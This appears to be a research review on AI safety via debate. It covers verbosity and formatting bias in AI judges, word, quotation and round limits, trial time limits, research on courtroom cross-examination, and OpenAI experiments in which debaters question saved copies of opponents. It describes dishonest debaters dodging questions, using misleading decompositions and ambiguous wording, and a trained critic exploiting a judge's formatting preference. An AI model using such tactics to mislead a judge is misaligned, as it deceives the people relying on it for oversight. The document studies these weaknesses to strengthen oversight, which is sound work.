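| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.004 |

None of the 21 correlations reached 0.011, and the models included several released in early 2026. Yet three of the five judges in the table clearly preferred padded answers when the content was the same. The results may differ because ordinary answers vary in quality, and a judge relies less on length when it can detect that variation. If so, verbosity bias would matter most in close cases, which are also where debate is most needed. Norman and colleagues also used only one set of instructions for comparing answers, and different instructions could give different results.

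Neither experiment involved debates or debaters trained against the judge. A judge with little bias on ordinary text may still have a weakness that a critic can find over thousands of training steps.

Judges sometimes have good reason to prefer the longer text. When Soumik cut answers off partway, all five models chose the complete version in at least 88% of pairs. Formatting was a bigger problem than length. Four of the five models strongly favoured answers with headings, bold type and similar formatting over the same content in plain prose, while two human annotators chose the formatted version only 57% of the time on average. A word limit doesn't stop debaters from using formatting to sway the judge. The DeepMind critic used bold type, which suggests that a protocol may need to strip out formatting too.

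People also favour length, though *MTalk-Bench* (2025) measured a smaller bias in human judges (12.9%) than in AI judges (17.3%) on spoken conversations. To test for the same bias in debates, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read one debate between AI models about who committed the crime in a detective story. In some debates, they made one side wordier. Verdicts shifted 11.1 percentage points towards the wordier side, but chance could explain the shift (p = 0.052). Across wordiness and three other rhetorical tricks, including needless jargon, the average shift was 8.6 points, which was statistically significant.

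That figure is hard to apply to other debates. The wordier side gained an extra supporting reason, so length was not the only change. The opponent's speeches stayed the same, so the opponent never answered the added material. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the change had swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way. They also gave the tricks to the correct side and the wrong side alike, so the shift measures how far the judges could be moved, not how much accuracy they lost.

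Long arguments may be harder to assess. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) asked AI models to rank the arguments in online debates and compared their rankings with those of a formal theory of argument. With plain instructions, the models matched the theory best on the shortest arguments and less well on longer ones, though agreement rose slightly for the longest. The theory's rankings don't take into account the facts in dispute, so agreement with them doesn't show that a model reached the truth.

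### Limits on quoted evidence

In the New York University experiment, the two debaters could together quote up to 1.8% of an average story in each round. Michael and colleagues limited quotation because debaters with unlimited space could eventually have revealed the whole story, and the judge would no longer have needed their help. Judges in debates needed 61% as much quoted evidence as judges in consultancies, and were right more often.

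When judges can't see the source, quotations seem to be a better use of limited space than arguments. Khan and colleagues tried debates with only quotations, only arguments, or both. AI judges were most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone, because debaters defending a wrong answer can lie more easily in their own words. The team still allowed both in its main experiments because debates with both read more naturally.

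Choosing the right quotation also matters. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the debater defending the correct answer had used evidence poorly. Often the story contained a passage that would have settled the question, but the debater left it out or repeated an earlier quotation. A larger allowance might give such a debater more chances to find the passage, but it would also let the opponent quote selectively more often. These experiments compared kinds of text, not amounts, so they do not show how much quotation to allow.

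### Limits on the whole debate

A protocol can deduct points from the judge's score for each extra round instead of fixing the debate's length in advance. Michael and colleagues scored judges by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Raising that probability from 80% to about 83% offsets the penalty for one round, so a judge at 80% who expects a smaller gain should stop.

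Debates under this rule were only 68% as long as consultancies, but judges often stopped too soon. In 33% of their mistakes, they ended the session after a single round or immediately after changing their minds, so the debaters could not respond to the judge's final reasoning. A minimum length, or a compulsory extra round whenever the judge changes sides, could prevent some of these mistakes, though not necessarily all. Khan and colleagues fixed their debates at three rounds partly to prevent early stopping.

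Longer debates can also make weak judges less accurate. When the same team extended debates to as many as six rounds, GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate, but the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second round. Human judges might respond differently, and 44% of those surveyed thought more than three rounds would be useful.

Software can also decide during a debate when to end it. In *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2024), AI advocates argue for two competing chatbot answers while a judge scores each round. The debate ends when the scores settle or when it reaches a limit on rounds or tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). Of 1,200 debates with a maximum of five rounds, 58% ended by the second round. Stopping early used 40% fewer tokens than holding all five rounds, and forcing debates to continue after the scores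 had settled changed only 6% of verdicts, mostly in near-ties.

Harrasse and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with human preferences, so their experiment shows that stopping early saved money without making the verdicts less like those of human raters. They also tried using more advocates instead of more rounds. With three advocates per answer and a single round, the verdicts agreed with human raters 85.1% of the time, compared with 86.3% for the longer debates, and the process used about a third fewer tokens.

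Work on group discussions between models measures accuracy against known answers. *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) compared discussions with a small, fixed number of rounds to longer discussions and to discussions that stopped once the answers met a set condition. The short discussions had the highest average accuracy and used the fewest tokens, though the differences in accuracy were generally small.

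A good stopping rule does not make up for a poor way of choosing the answer. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) trained a model both to end discussions and to pick the final answer. On a set of school mathematics problems, groups were right 83.8% of the time when the model did both, but 79.4% when it only decided when to stop and a majority vote chose the answer. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) also presents its stopping rule as a way to control the amount of computation, not as a way to improve answers.

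*Think More or Read More?* (2026) analyses groups of models in which each model has a single token budget for reading and reasoning, so every token it uses to read another model's message leaves one fewer for its own reasoning. If the budget is tight, adding a participant can lower the group's accuracy, because each model has too few tokens left to work through the problem. A long transcript could likewise make an AI judge with a fixed budget less accurate.

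In theory, the judge need not read most of the debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how many bits of a transcript a judge must inspect to decide correctly. If a circuit of *s* logical operations can compute the answer, the judge needs at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits. For a billion operations, that is about 33 bits, less than five letters of ordinary computer text. The result assumes the best possible debaters and a judge who checks those bits without error. Even so, it shows that a limit on what the judge must check can be far tighter than a limit on what the debaters may write.

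### Trial clocks and oral argument

Courts limit time rather than words, using a trial clock that gives each side a fixed number of hours to present its case. To set these limits, US federal judges can rely on a rule of evidence that directs them to make the presentation of evidence effective for finding the truth and to avoid wasting time. The practice spread through state and federal courts after a 1977 ruling by Judge Newman in Connecticut, according to a newsletter from IADC (2018), an association of defence lawyers. Some judges limit only part of the trial, such as jury selection, the opening and closing speeches, or the evidence.

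Supporters of time limits mostly argue that they reduce cost and improve efficiency. In *The Shot Clock Comes to Trial*, Longan points out that federal judges were spending less and less time on civil trials, even though verdicts help other litigants settle on fair terms. If trial time is scarce, courts should use it efficiently. In *Time Limits as Incentives in an Adversary System*, Keeton treats limits as a way to control excesses in both trials and trial preparation.

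A judge writing in the Civil Jury Project's *Time Limits in Civil Jury Trials* reports never having had to cut off a lawyer in the middle of an examination. In this judge's experience, lawyers adapt once they know the rules and can nearly always finish a closing argument in under an hour. The project, based at New York University, had already called time limits "the most promising innovation" in a 2015 survey on jury trials.

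In *The Trouble with Trial Time Limits*, Engstrom (2018) warns against routinely imposing time limits on trials. Engstrom observes that others have either ignored these limits or praised them for making trials cheaper and easier for jurors to understand, and challenges the favorable view.

None of these arguments is based on measurements of whether trial clocks make verdicts more accurate. Jurors may well understand a shorter trial better, since they have less to remember, but that would not help if a lawyer had dropped the witness who could have settled the case. Equal time can also put one side at a disadvantage. A claimant who must prove four separate points may need more time than a defendant who can win by defeating one. And if cross-examination counts against the time of the lawyer asking the questions, a witness who gives long, evasive answers uses up that lawyer's time.

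Time limits on speeches are less likely to deprive judges of information in an appeal than jurors in a trial, because appeal judges also read written arguments and jurors generally don't. The US Supreme Court, for example, usually gives each side half an hour, but the justices have already read the written arguments, so they may already know a point that a lawyer runs out of time to make.

### Fast speaking and unanswered arguments

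Tournaments limit speeches by time rather than word count, and policy debaters have responded by speaking faster, which they call spreading. Many exceed 300 words a minute, roughly twice the speed of conversation. Judges in this format generally treat an unanswered argument as conceded for the rest of the debate.

Timing speeches and counting unanswered points as conceded together reward debaters for making more points. Suppose the negative side makes 24 points in an eight-minute speech, at 20 seconds each. If the affirmative side also needs 20 seconds per point, it can answer only 15 of them in its five-minute reply, and the other nine count as conceded. To answer all 24, it has to speak 60% faster, which gives the negative side a reason to speed up too. A word limit would remove this incentive, because speaking faster would no longer let either side say more.

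The rule about unanswered arguments keeps judges from deciding the debate on their own opinions. It can make the verdict less accurate in a debate about facts, because an unanswered claim may still be false, but not in a tournament, where the motion usually has no correct answer.

Shortening speeches does not by itself stop a debater from making more false claims than the opponent has room to refute. Suppose a false claim takes 10 words to make and 50 to refute. If each debater has 150 words, one can make 15 false claims and the other can refute three, leaving 12 unanswered. If each has 50 words, one can make five and the other can refute one, leaving four. The shorter limit leaves much less work for a judge who checks unanswered claims, but a judge who treats them as conceded may be misled under either limit.

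Failing to reply hurts correct debaters. In the experiments of Khan and colleagues, the correct debater had not responded adequately to the opponent's arguments in 26% of the debates that human judges got wrong. In Glazer and Rubinstein's model, however, the judge can learn from a missing reply, because a debater who had a better one would have used it. That inference works only if the debater had room to reply, so the tighter the limit on speeches, the less a judge should read into a missing reply.

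## Cross-examination in court

A debater giving a speech can leave out an awkward point. Cross-examination makes this harder, because one side can ask the other side's witness about it, and the judge or jury hears the answer.

In a common-law trial, the lawyer who calls a witness starts with direct examination, usually asking open questions such as "What happened next?" The opposing lawyer then cross-examines the witness. The first lawyer may then ask more questions, in redirect examination, to repair any damage to the testimony.

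Cross-examiners rely mainly on leading questions, which suggest their own answer, such as "It was too dark to see his face, wasn't it?" They avoid open questions because a free answer might hurt their case. They also learn not to ask "one question too many", which would let the witness explain an apparent contradiction. The lawyer who called the witness can then ask that question on redirect.

According to *Disorder in the courtroom* (Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne, 2012), a cross-examiner tries to get the witness to agree with facts that help the lawyer's case, and to discredit harmful testimony or the person who gave it. The lawyer does this to win, though either tactic can also help a jury find the truth.

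### Wigmore's claim and its critics

The American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". In the same treatise, he warned that a lawyer can use it to "make the truth appear like falsehood".

*Cross-Examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2021) collects some of the objections to the practice. Langbein, another legal scholar, dismissed Wigmore's praise in 1985 as "nothing more than an article of faith". Frankel, an American judge, called cross-examination, like other powerful weapons, "equally lethal for heroes and villains".

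If cross-examination broke honest and dishonest witnesses equally often, a rational judge would learn nothing from seeing a witness break and would ignore it. It has to break dishonest witnesses more often, but even that may not be enough to make disbelieving everyone who breaks a good rule. Suppose it breaks 80% of liars and 40% of honest witnesses. If half of all witnesses lie, two-thirds of those who break are liars. But if only one in ten lies, then out of every 100 witnesses, 8 liars and 36 honest witnesses break, and a judge who disbelieved all of them would usually be wrong.

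### Child witnesses who change their answers

Zajac and two colleagues studied transcripts of sexual abuse trials in which the complainants were 5 to 13 years old. Under cross-examination, 75% of the children changed at least one part of their testimony, and some withdrew their allegations altogether. Kebbell explains in *Witness Accuracy* that nobody knows what happened in such cases, so researchers show people an event and question them about it later.

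In an experiment published in 2003, Zajac and Hayne took five- and six-year-olds on a surprise visit to a police station. Six weeks later, an interviewer asked them to describe the visit and answer four yes-or-no questions. Eight months after that, the children watched a video of the interview, and a questioner tried to talk them out of all four answers, right or wrong. For example, the questioner might ask a child who remembered trying on handcuffs whether someone had just told them to say so.

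Zajac and colleagues report that 85% of the children changed at least one answer under cross-examination and 33% changed all of them. They were as likely to abandon a correct answer as to correct a mistake, and their accuracy ended up no better than chance. Accuracy was also no better than chance among the many children who had answered everything correctly the first time.

When Zajac and Hayne repeated the experiment with nine- and ten-year-olds, the children changed 43% of their correct answers. They changed a larger share of their incorrect ones, but their overall accuracy still fell considerably.

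Answering questions a second time can itself lower accuracy, so O'Neill and Zajac (2012) repeated the original questions to some children and cross-examined others. Accuracy fell in both groups, but it fell several times more after cross-examination. With an AI debater, researchers could avoid the effect of repetition by using fresh copies.

Most of these children had told the truth at first, so cross-examination had few errors to correct. Fogliati and Bussey (2015), in *The effects of cross-examination on children's coached reports*, also tested children who had lied. They staged an event for 149 children in kindergarten and third grade. Some saw a transgression and were free to report it, some saw one but were coached to deny it, and some were coached to allege one they had not seen. Most of the coached children complied in the first interview.

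In the second interview, the children faced either the same kind of direct questions or a cross-examination. Cross-examination was better at getting children who had lied under coaching to tell the truth about the transgression. But it also led uncoached children to withdraw true allegations and made children less accurate about neutral events.

Cross-examination can make testimony more or less accurate, depending on how accurate the witness was beforehand. Suppose two witnesses each answer 100 yes-or-no questions and, under pressure, change 40% of their correct answers and 60% of their wrong ones. A witness who started with 80 correct answers loses 32 and gains 12, finishing with 60. One who started with 30 loses 12 and gains 42, also finishing with 60.

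### Adults and confusing questions

Adults also give way under pressure. Valentine and Maras (2011), in *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony*, showed 22 students a video of a staged theft. Some watched alone, and others watched in pairs and discussed it afterwards, unaware that their partner had seen a slightly different version. About four weeks later, a trainee barrister cross-examined them all and tried to change their answers on four points.

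Under cross-examination, 73% of the students changed at least one of their four answers and 14% changed three, but nobody changed all four. They changed both correct and incorrect answers, and their accuracy fell by 26%. Students who had discussed the video were less accurate at first than those who had watched it alone, but the two groups were equally accurate after cross-examination.

Some of the damage comes from how lawyers phrase questions. Kebbell and Johnson (2000), in *Lawyers' questioning*, showed 28 people a five-minute film of an assault and questioned them a week later. Half were asked confusing questions of the kind lawyers use, containing negatives, double negatives, difficult words or several questions in one. The other half were asked simpler versions. The confusing questions produced less accurate answers. Each person was questioned only once, so the experiment doesn't show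 whether such questions make people change their answers.

In a later experiment, Kebbell, Evans and Johnson (2010) found that people asked cross-examination-style questions were 41% less accurate than people asked simple ones. Henderson and Buries (2014), in *Confusion in the courtroom*, likewise found that confusing questions reduced accurate recall of an unusual event. Their results also suggested that such questions make a witness's confidence a weaker sign of accuracy, which could mislead jurors who give more weight to confident answers.

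The effect of leading questions is less clear. Kebbell and Giles (2000) found that negatives and double negatives lowered accuracy but leading questions did not, while Wheatcroft and Woods (2010) found that leading questions lowered it. Both experiments had only about 10 to 20 people in each condition, so neither is strong evidence.

A confusing question can also lead a witness who remembers the event clearly to give a wrong answer. If a lawyer asks "Is it not true that the man did not drop the bag?", a witness who saw him drop it may not know whether to answer yes or no. A rule requiring plain questions could prevent such errors without stopping a lawyer from challenging the witness.

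### What jurors learn from it

Jurors can still reach accurate verdicts when cross-examination makes testimony less accurate, because they also see how a witness responds to questions. In an experiment by Turtle and Wells (1988), which Zajac and colleagues describe, children aged 8 and 12 and adults watched a film of a simulated abduction. The next day, each answered ten direct questions and ten cross-examination questions. All three age groups were less accurate under cross-examination. But mock jurors who watched videos of the child witnesses and tried to work out what had happened in the film found the cross-examination more helpful than the direct examination.

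This is some of the best evidence for Wigmore's claim, since it concerns what the jurors learned. But Turtle and Wells gave no details of their questions, so it is hard to know how closely the questions resembled a lawyer's. In preliminary work, Zajac and Hayne also found signs that jurors can tell whether a child's changed answer has moved towards or away from the truth.

Jurors may also discount answers that a lawyer obtained unfairly. In another experiment by Zajac and Hayne (2012), mock jurors learned that a child had withdrawn an abuse allegation. The conviction rate dropped significantly if the questions that led to the withdrawal were suitable for a child, but not if they were unsuitable. This is a sensible way to treat a retraction, though the experiment did not test whether the convictions were correct.

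Evans, Lee and Lyon (2009) analysed 46 transcripts of child sexual abuse trials and found that the complexity of the cross-examination questions predicted the verdict in 83% of cases. Guilty verdicts were more common when the questions were more complex, so complexity did not seem to help the defence. Jurors may have sympathised with the child, or defence lawyers may have asked more complicated questions when the prosecution's case was already strong.

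Cross-examination seems less useful when a witness is sincere but mistaken. Eyewitnesses who are told they identified the right suspect tend to become more confident, even if they picked the wrong person, which makes it harder for others to tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones. *Cross-Examination Fails to Safeguard Against Feedback Effects on Eyewitness Testimony* (Lebensfeld and Smalarz, 2023) reports that adding a cross-examination did not solve this problem for 128 people who were shown eyewitness testimony.

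Cross-examination does not seem to help jurors recognise bad science. *Expert Evidence*, a summary of research from the psychologist Margaret Kovera's laboratory, describes an experiment by Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert (1999) based on a hostile workplace case. Cross-examining an expert witness did not make mock jurors more sensitive to flaws in the expert's research.

In real trials, the lawyer may not notice the flaw. Kovera and colleagues found that lawyers were poor at identifying flawed research, and that judges were as likely to admit flawed research as sound research. An opposing expert is better able to find the flaw, and in one of the group's studies, experts did find flaws when asked to testify against a colleague.

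However, when Levett and Kovera (2008) had an opposing expert explain the flaws to mock jurors, the jurors became more sceptical of expert evidence in general but no better at distinguishing good research from bad. They seemed to conclude that experts say whatever their clients pay for, or that the disagreement showed a lack of scientific consensus.

Scepticism towards all experts can make jurors less accurate. Suppose 70 of 100 experts present sound research and jurors believe 80% of experts, regardless of the quality of their work. The jurors correctly believe 56 sound experts and correctly reject 6 unsound ones, so they make 62 correct judgments. If opposing experts reduce belief to 50% for sound and unsound experts alike, jurors correctly believe 35 and correctly reject 15, so they make 50 correct judgments. The same scepticism would raise accuracy if most experts were unsound.

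Some Australian and Canadian courts have the two sides' experts write a joint report before trial, setting out where they agree and disagree. The experts then testify together about their disagreements and question each other, after which the judge and lawyers question them. This could stop jurors from mistaking a narrow disagreement for a lack of any consensus, but they would still have to decide who is right.

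### How questioning can replace investigation

In all these experiments, the evidence is fixed. But lawyers decide how much to investigate before a trial, and the prospect of cross-examination may change that decision. Fluet and Lanzi illustrate this with a hypothetical malpractice suit.

A patient sues a doctor after a treatment causes harm. Negligent treatment, which 5% of patients receive, always causes this harm. Careful treatment causes it only in the 2.5% of patients who have a particular condition. Half of all patients have an old record showing whether they have the condition. Patients produce the record if it helps them and hide it if it doesn't, but the doctor finds a hidden record 70% of the time. The court sides with the patient only if negligence is more likely than not.

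Out of 400,000 patients, 29,500 would suffer harm and sue.

| Patient's old record | Doctor was negligent | Doctor was careful |
|---|---|---|
| Shows no condition | 9,750 | 0 |
| Does not exist | 10,000 | 4,750 |
| Shows the condition | 250 | 4,750 |

Without cross-examination, the doctor finds 3,500 of the 5,000 damaging records and wins those cases. When neither side produces a record, negligence is 62% likely, so the court sides with the patient. It therefore rules against careful doctors in 6,175 cases, or 20.9% of the total, which is the error rate Fluet and Lanzi report. They leave out 175 patients who lose because of a damaging record even though their doctor was negligent. Including them raises the error rate to 21.5%.

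Now suppose the doctor's lawyer can cross-examine a patient who has produced no record. The questioning exposes every patient who is hiding a record, but it also makes 25.7% of the patients who have none appear to be hiding one. Half of all the patients who appear to be hiding a record had negligent doctors. Negligence is then no longer more likely than not in these cases, so the court sides with the doctor.

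Cross-examination does not change the total number of errors, because it lets one negligent doctor escape for every careful doctor it saves. The doctor's lawyer could choose questions that fewer honest patients would fail, but harsher questions win more cases. The only limit is that if the questions are too harsh, a patient's failing them no longer persuades the court.

The doctor then has no reason to keep searching for records, since the questioning exposes any that are hidden. The court knows this and becomes more suspicious of any patient who produces no record, which lets the lawyer question patients even more harshly. Fluet and Lanzi report that 92.3% of patients without a record now appear to be hiding one, and that the error rate rises to 0.334.

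These last two figures are slightly too high. With a false alarm rate of 92.3%, the paper's formula gives a 50.9% probability of negligence after a patient fails, so the patient would win. The highest rate at which the doctor would win in that case is 85.7%, which gives an error rate of 32.2%. The table uses the corrected figures and shows the published error rates for comparison.

| | Careful doctor loses | Negligent doctor wins | Error rate | Published rate |
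|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cross-examination | 6,175 | 175 | 21.5% | 20.9% |
| Cross-examination, doctor still searches | 3,529 | 2,821 | 21.5% | 20.9% |
| Cross-examination, doctor stops searching | 679 | 8,821 | 32.2% | 33.4% |

The corrections do not affect the argument. Accuracy falls because the court no longer sees the 3,500 damaging records the doctor used to find. Those records had led to the right verdict 95% of the time, and cross-examination is a less reliable substitute. It also changes whom the errors harm, and almost all of them now harm patients with negligent doctors.

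### Why redirect helps, and when it is not enough

The published version, *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026), replaces the malpractice suit with a more general model. A claimant and a defendant each decide how hard to look for evidence. There is always one piece, which points to the right answer 70% of the time in the numerical example. Half the time there is also a second piece that settles the case. A claimant who finds both may show the court only the favourable one, and cross-examination tests whether the claimant is hiding evidence.

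Redirect helps because it can distinguish between witnesses who seemed equally evasive under cross-examination. Suppose 100 witnesses look evasive after cross-examination, and 50 of them are hiding something. A court that rejects all 100 is wrong about the 50 who are not. On redirect, the witnesses' own lawyers ask them for an explanation. Sixty give a plausible one, though 18 of them are hiding something. The other 40 cannot, and 32 of them are hiding something. If the court accepts the 60 and rejects the 40, it wrongly accepts 18 and wrongly rejects 8, so it is wrong about 26 instead of 50.

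A cross-examiner who expects redirect also has less reason to ask questions that merely make an honest witness look bad, because the other lawyer will undo the damage. In the model, the questions still asked are those a neutral examiner would choose to minimise errors, given the evidence the parties have found.

However, the claimant still looks for less evidence than they would without questioning, because a claimant who finds evidence may fail the cross-examination. The table shows the results for two kinds of questioning, one in which a claimant's answers seldom suggest concealment and one in which they often do.

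| Procedure | Claimant finds evidence | Defendant finds evidence | Honest claimants who fail | Concealing claimants who fail | Court is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 85.6% | 50.3% | – | – | 76.8% |
| Answers seldom suggest concealment: cross only | 79.4% | 30.8% | 44.0% | 84.9% | 73.7% |
| Answers seldom suggest concealment: cross and redirect | 84.4% | 41.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 77.4% |
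| Answers often suggest concealment: cross only | 76.3% | 13.3% | 64.6% | 99.4% | 71.7% |
| Answers often suggest concealment: cross and redirect | 82.7% | 38.4% | 18.8% | 64.9% | 76.0% |

A court that saw all the evidence would be right 85% of the time. Cross-examination alone lowers accuracy by three to five percentage points compared with no questioning. Adding redirect recovers most or all of that loss, leaving accuracy 0.6 points above no questioning in one case and 0.8 points below it in the other. Redirect also saves some claimants who are hiding evidence from failing.

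Fluet and Lanzi conclude that a court should either allow no questioning or allow both cross-examination and redirect, though questions from the judge could substitute for redirect. This result holds even if the defendant's lawyer is too scrupulous to suggest concealment when they know there was none.

This result depends on the two lawyers being equally skilled. If the claimant's lawyer can't think of the right question, redirect adds nothing to cross-examination. The model also assumes that the court draws the right conclusion from every answer. Most importantly, parties in the model can hide evidence but cannot lie or misremember, so the model leaves out the false testimony that Wigmore thought cross-examination would expose.

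Experiments with children give some support to redirect examination. A week after cross-examining children, Righarts and colleagues asked them the original direct questions again. The children's accuracy returned to its earlier level, which suggests that most had given in to the questioner rather than forgotten what happened. But the new interviewer had accompanied them on the original visit, which may have made it easier for them to tell the truth.

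Redirect may also undo corrections made under cross-examination. In a small experiment by Crossman and colleagues, experienced trial lawyers questioned 12 children aged three to five, some of whom had formed false beliefs after suggestive interviews. Many of those children became accurate under cross-examination, but the overall improvement was not statistically significant, and Zajac and colleagues warn that such improvements may not last. They add that lawyers don't always use redirect, even after a child has withdrawn an allegation, and that jurors may still distrust a witness who has changed their story twice.

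Another safeguard is to restrict the questions. In one survey, more than 87% of judges said they made sure children could understand the questions. Yet in the 26 New Zealand transcripts that Davies and Seymour (1998) examined, nobody ever intervened to protect the child from inappropriate questions. England and South Africa allow an intermediary to put the lawyer's questions to a child, and English intermediaries may rephrase them. When Zajac and colleagues wrote their review, nobody had directly tested whether using intermediaries made children's evidence more accurate.

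### Lies that nobody tells

Much of the benefit of cross-examination may come before the trial. The American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner argued in 1999 that the threat of it keeps some witnesses from testifying at all and others from lying. An experiment that starts with a witness's statement cannot detect this benefit, because it leaves out the lies that the threat prevented. Penalties for false statements could also deter lying, but only if someone exposes the lie, which cross-examination may do.

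The prospect of cross-examination can deter honest witnesses from coming forward. Many children who had testified about sexual offences told researchers that they would not report such an offence again, and many named cross-examination as one of the most frightening parts of the trial. In the dispute over US college hearings on sexual assault, opponents of cross-examination argued that it would deter victims from reporting, while supporters argued that accused students had a right to it. Under one proposal, the accused would submit questions to a neutral examiner, who would choose the most useful ones.

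The right to question an accuser may make a hearing fairer even if it does not make the outcome more accurate. Deterrence does affect accuracy, and whether it helps depends on how many false claims it prevents for each true one it suppresses. None of the experiments here measured that ratio. In Fluet and Lanzi's model, cross-examination reduces misleading claims, but without redirect this benefit is smaller than the loss from weaker investigation.

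The experiments also differ from trials, which makes their results hard to apply to court. Zajac and colleagues used a fixed script of up to 40 questions, while a lawyer can adapt to each answer and may question a child for hours. Their interviewers were polite, the children were at school, and the events were usually pleasant outings. A hostile questioner and an unfamiliar courtroom could make witnesses yield more often. But a child who knows the outcome matters might resist harder than one talking about a school trip.

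Researchers could test whether the prospect of cross-examination deters lying by warning half of their participants, before they give any statement, that they will be cross-examined. Some participants would have a reason to lie and others would not, and all could decline to testify. Mock jurors would then decide each case after direct testimony alone, after direct testimony and cross-examination, or after both of those and redirect. The experiment would show how many lies the warning prevented, how many honest witnesses it drove away, and whether the jurors reached the right verdict more often.

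## Cross-examination and narrowing of the dispute between AI debaters

A witness in court remembers earlier questions and can often guess where the next ones are leading. An AI debater loses this advantage if its opponent can question a copy of it saved earlier in the debate. Researchers at OpenAI developed such a rule in late 2019, as one of several changes meant to fix debates that kept going wrong.

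Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020), in *Writeup*, used human debaters as stand-ins for capable AI models. One debater defended the correct answer and had to be honest, while the other defended a clearly worse answer and could say anything. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics but confuse most people. One question was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts (it stays the same). The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

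### Why free-form debates failed

At first, the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, up to 350 characters at a time. The debates didn't work reliably, even with able, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on the task.

The dishonest debater could often avoid difficult questions. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice were denser in some places than in others. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand, then changed the subject by asking a new question. Judges found it hard to keep track of which objections had been answered, and the debaters often repeated their most persuasive points without settling any of them.

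The dishonest debater could also control the framework of the debate by breaking the problem down misleadingly and then making claims that were each true. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they spent their time attacking this framework than when they presented their own case.

The team therefore made the rules symmetrical. Both debaters present their cases at the same time, and then each objects to the other's case. As in AI debates with simultaneous turns, this also removes any advantage from speaking first or last.

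### Narrowing the debate to one claim

Under the new rules, each debater supports an answer with two to four smaller claims, then lists objections to the opponent's case. The opponent concedes or challenges each objection. One of the challenged objections becomes the only subject of the next round, and the process repeats until no challenged objections remain or the debate reaches its round limit. The judge then decides the last and narrowest dispute, and whoever wins it wins the debate.

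Suppose a debater claims there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. To support this, the debater claims there are five primes up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. The opponent accepts the second claim, since 11, 13, 17 and 19 are prime, but objects to the first, since the only primes up to 10 are 2, 3, 5 and 7. The next round splits the first claim in the same way, and so on until the debaters disagree about whether a single number, such as 9, is prime. The judge can settle that without counting the primes.

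This works because a false total must have at least one false part, so the dishonest debater can choose where to put the error but cannot remove it.

Narrowing also makes the result depend on one small judgement, so an honest debater who pursues the wrong objection can lose the whole debate. To test the rules under hard conditions, the team let the dishonest debater choose which challenged objection to pursue. They told judges to assume that exactly one debater was honest, so a judge who caught a debater lying could decide the debate without weighing the rest of the arguments.

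### Short claims and ambiguous words

The main claim and its supporting claims could total at most 250 characters, which left little room to define terms. Suppose the debater in the primes example supports the claim that there are five primes up to 10 by saying that there are three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". The argument then depends on whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5.

| Meaning of "between 5 and 10" | Primes in the range | What is wrong with the argument |
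|---|---|---|
| 5 counts | 5 and 7 | The total counts 5 twice |
| 5 does not count | 7 | The range contains one prime, not two |

The argument fails under either meaning, but the honest debater has to choose which flaw to attack without knowing which meaning the opponent will adopt. If the honest debater says the range contains only one prime, the opponent can reply that 5 counts. If they attack the addition, the opponent can reply that 5 doesn't count. Narrowing makes the trick easier, because the next round deals with only one of the two flaws.

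An honest debater could easily explain this example, but the physics debates were harder. One dishonest debater argued that when the trapped air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't make the water spill over. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill over, but its displacement doesn't increase. The honest debater had too little space to explain this, and attempts did not reliably work.

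The judge cannot simply rule against any debater who makes an ambiguous claim, because honest debaters make them too.

### Questioning copies of the opponent

To deal with ambiguity, the team let each debater question a copy of the opponent as it was just after writing a claim. The copy has no access to the later debate, so it can't adapt its answer to the questioner's planned attack. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, describes this as erasing the opponent's memory of the debate and asking it to commit to whether a statement is true. With a language model, a developer only has to rerun the model without the later messages.

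In the primes example, the honest debater asks a copy to define "between 5 and 10" using the symbols <, > and =. The copy answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10, so 5 doesn't count. The honest debater can now show the judge this definition and attack the claim that the range contains two primes. If the copy had said that 5 counts, the honest debater would have attacked the addition.

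The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the parts that a debater quotes. A debater may ask the same question roughly ten times and choose which answer to show. If the answers contradict each other, the debater can show that to the judge.

Asking several copies of an opponent the same question is a good way to expose one that avoids committing to an answer. Suppose each copy has a 60% chance of answering yes and a 40% chance of answering no. There is then a 99% chance that ten copies will contradict each other. But an honest model's answers can also vary by chance. If each copy has a 5% chance of giving a stray answer, ten copies will produce a contradiction about 40% of the time. A judge who saw only selected quotations couldn't distinguish the evasive model from the honest one, so it would be safer to show the judge all ten answers.

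Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several debates, but they reported only examples and did not compare judges' accuracy with and without it.

### Problems with the new rules

Human debaters cannot save copies of themselves, so the team devised two substitutes. In the first, if a debater gives an unexpected answer about an earlier claim, the debate returns to that claim and continues from there. This requires good faith, since a losing debater could keep sending the debate back.

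The second substitute uses teams of two, with one member of each team out of the room. If debater A suspects that debater B has changed the meaning of a claim, B's partner reads the debate only up to that claim and answers the same question as B. A's partner sees both answers and guesses which came from B's partner. If the guess is right, A's team wins. The researchers had not tried this when they described it, and a reader pointed out a weakness. A blind guess is right half the time, so a team with a 10% chance of persuading the judge could raise its chances to 50% by making a baseless accusation.

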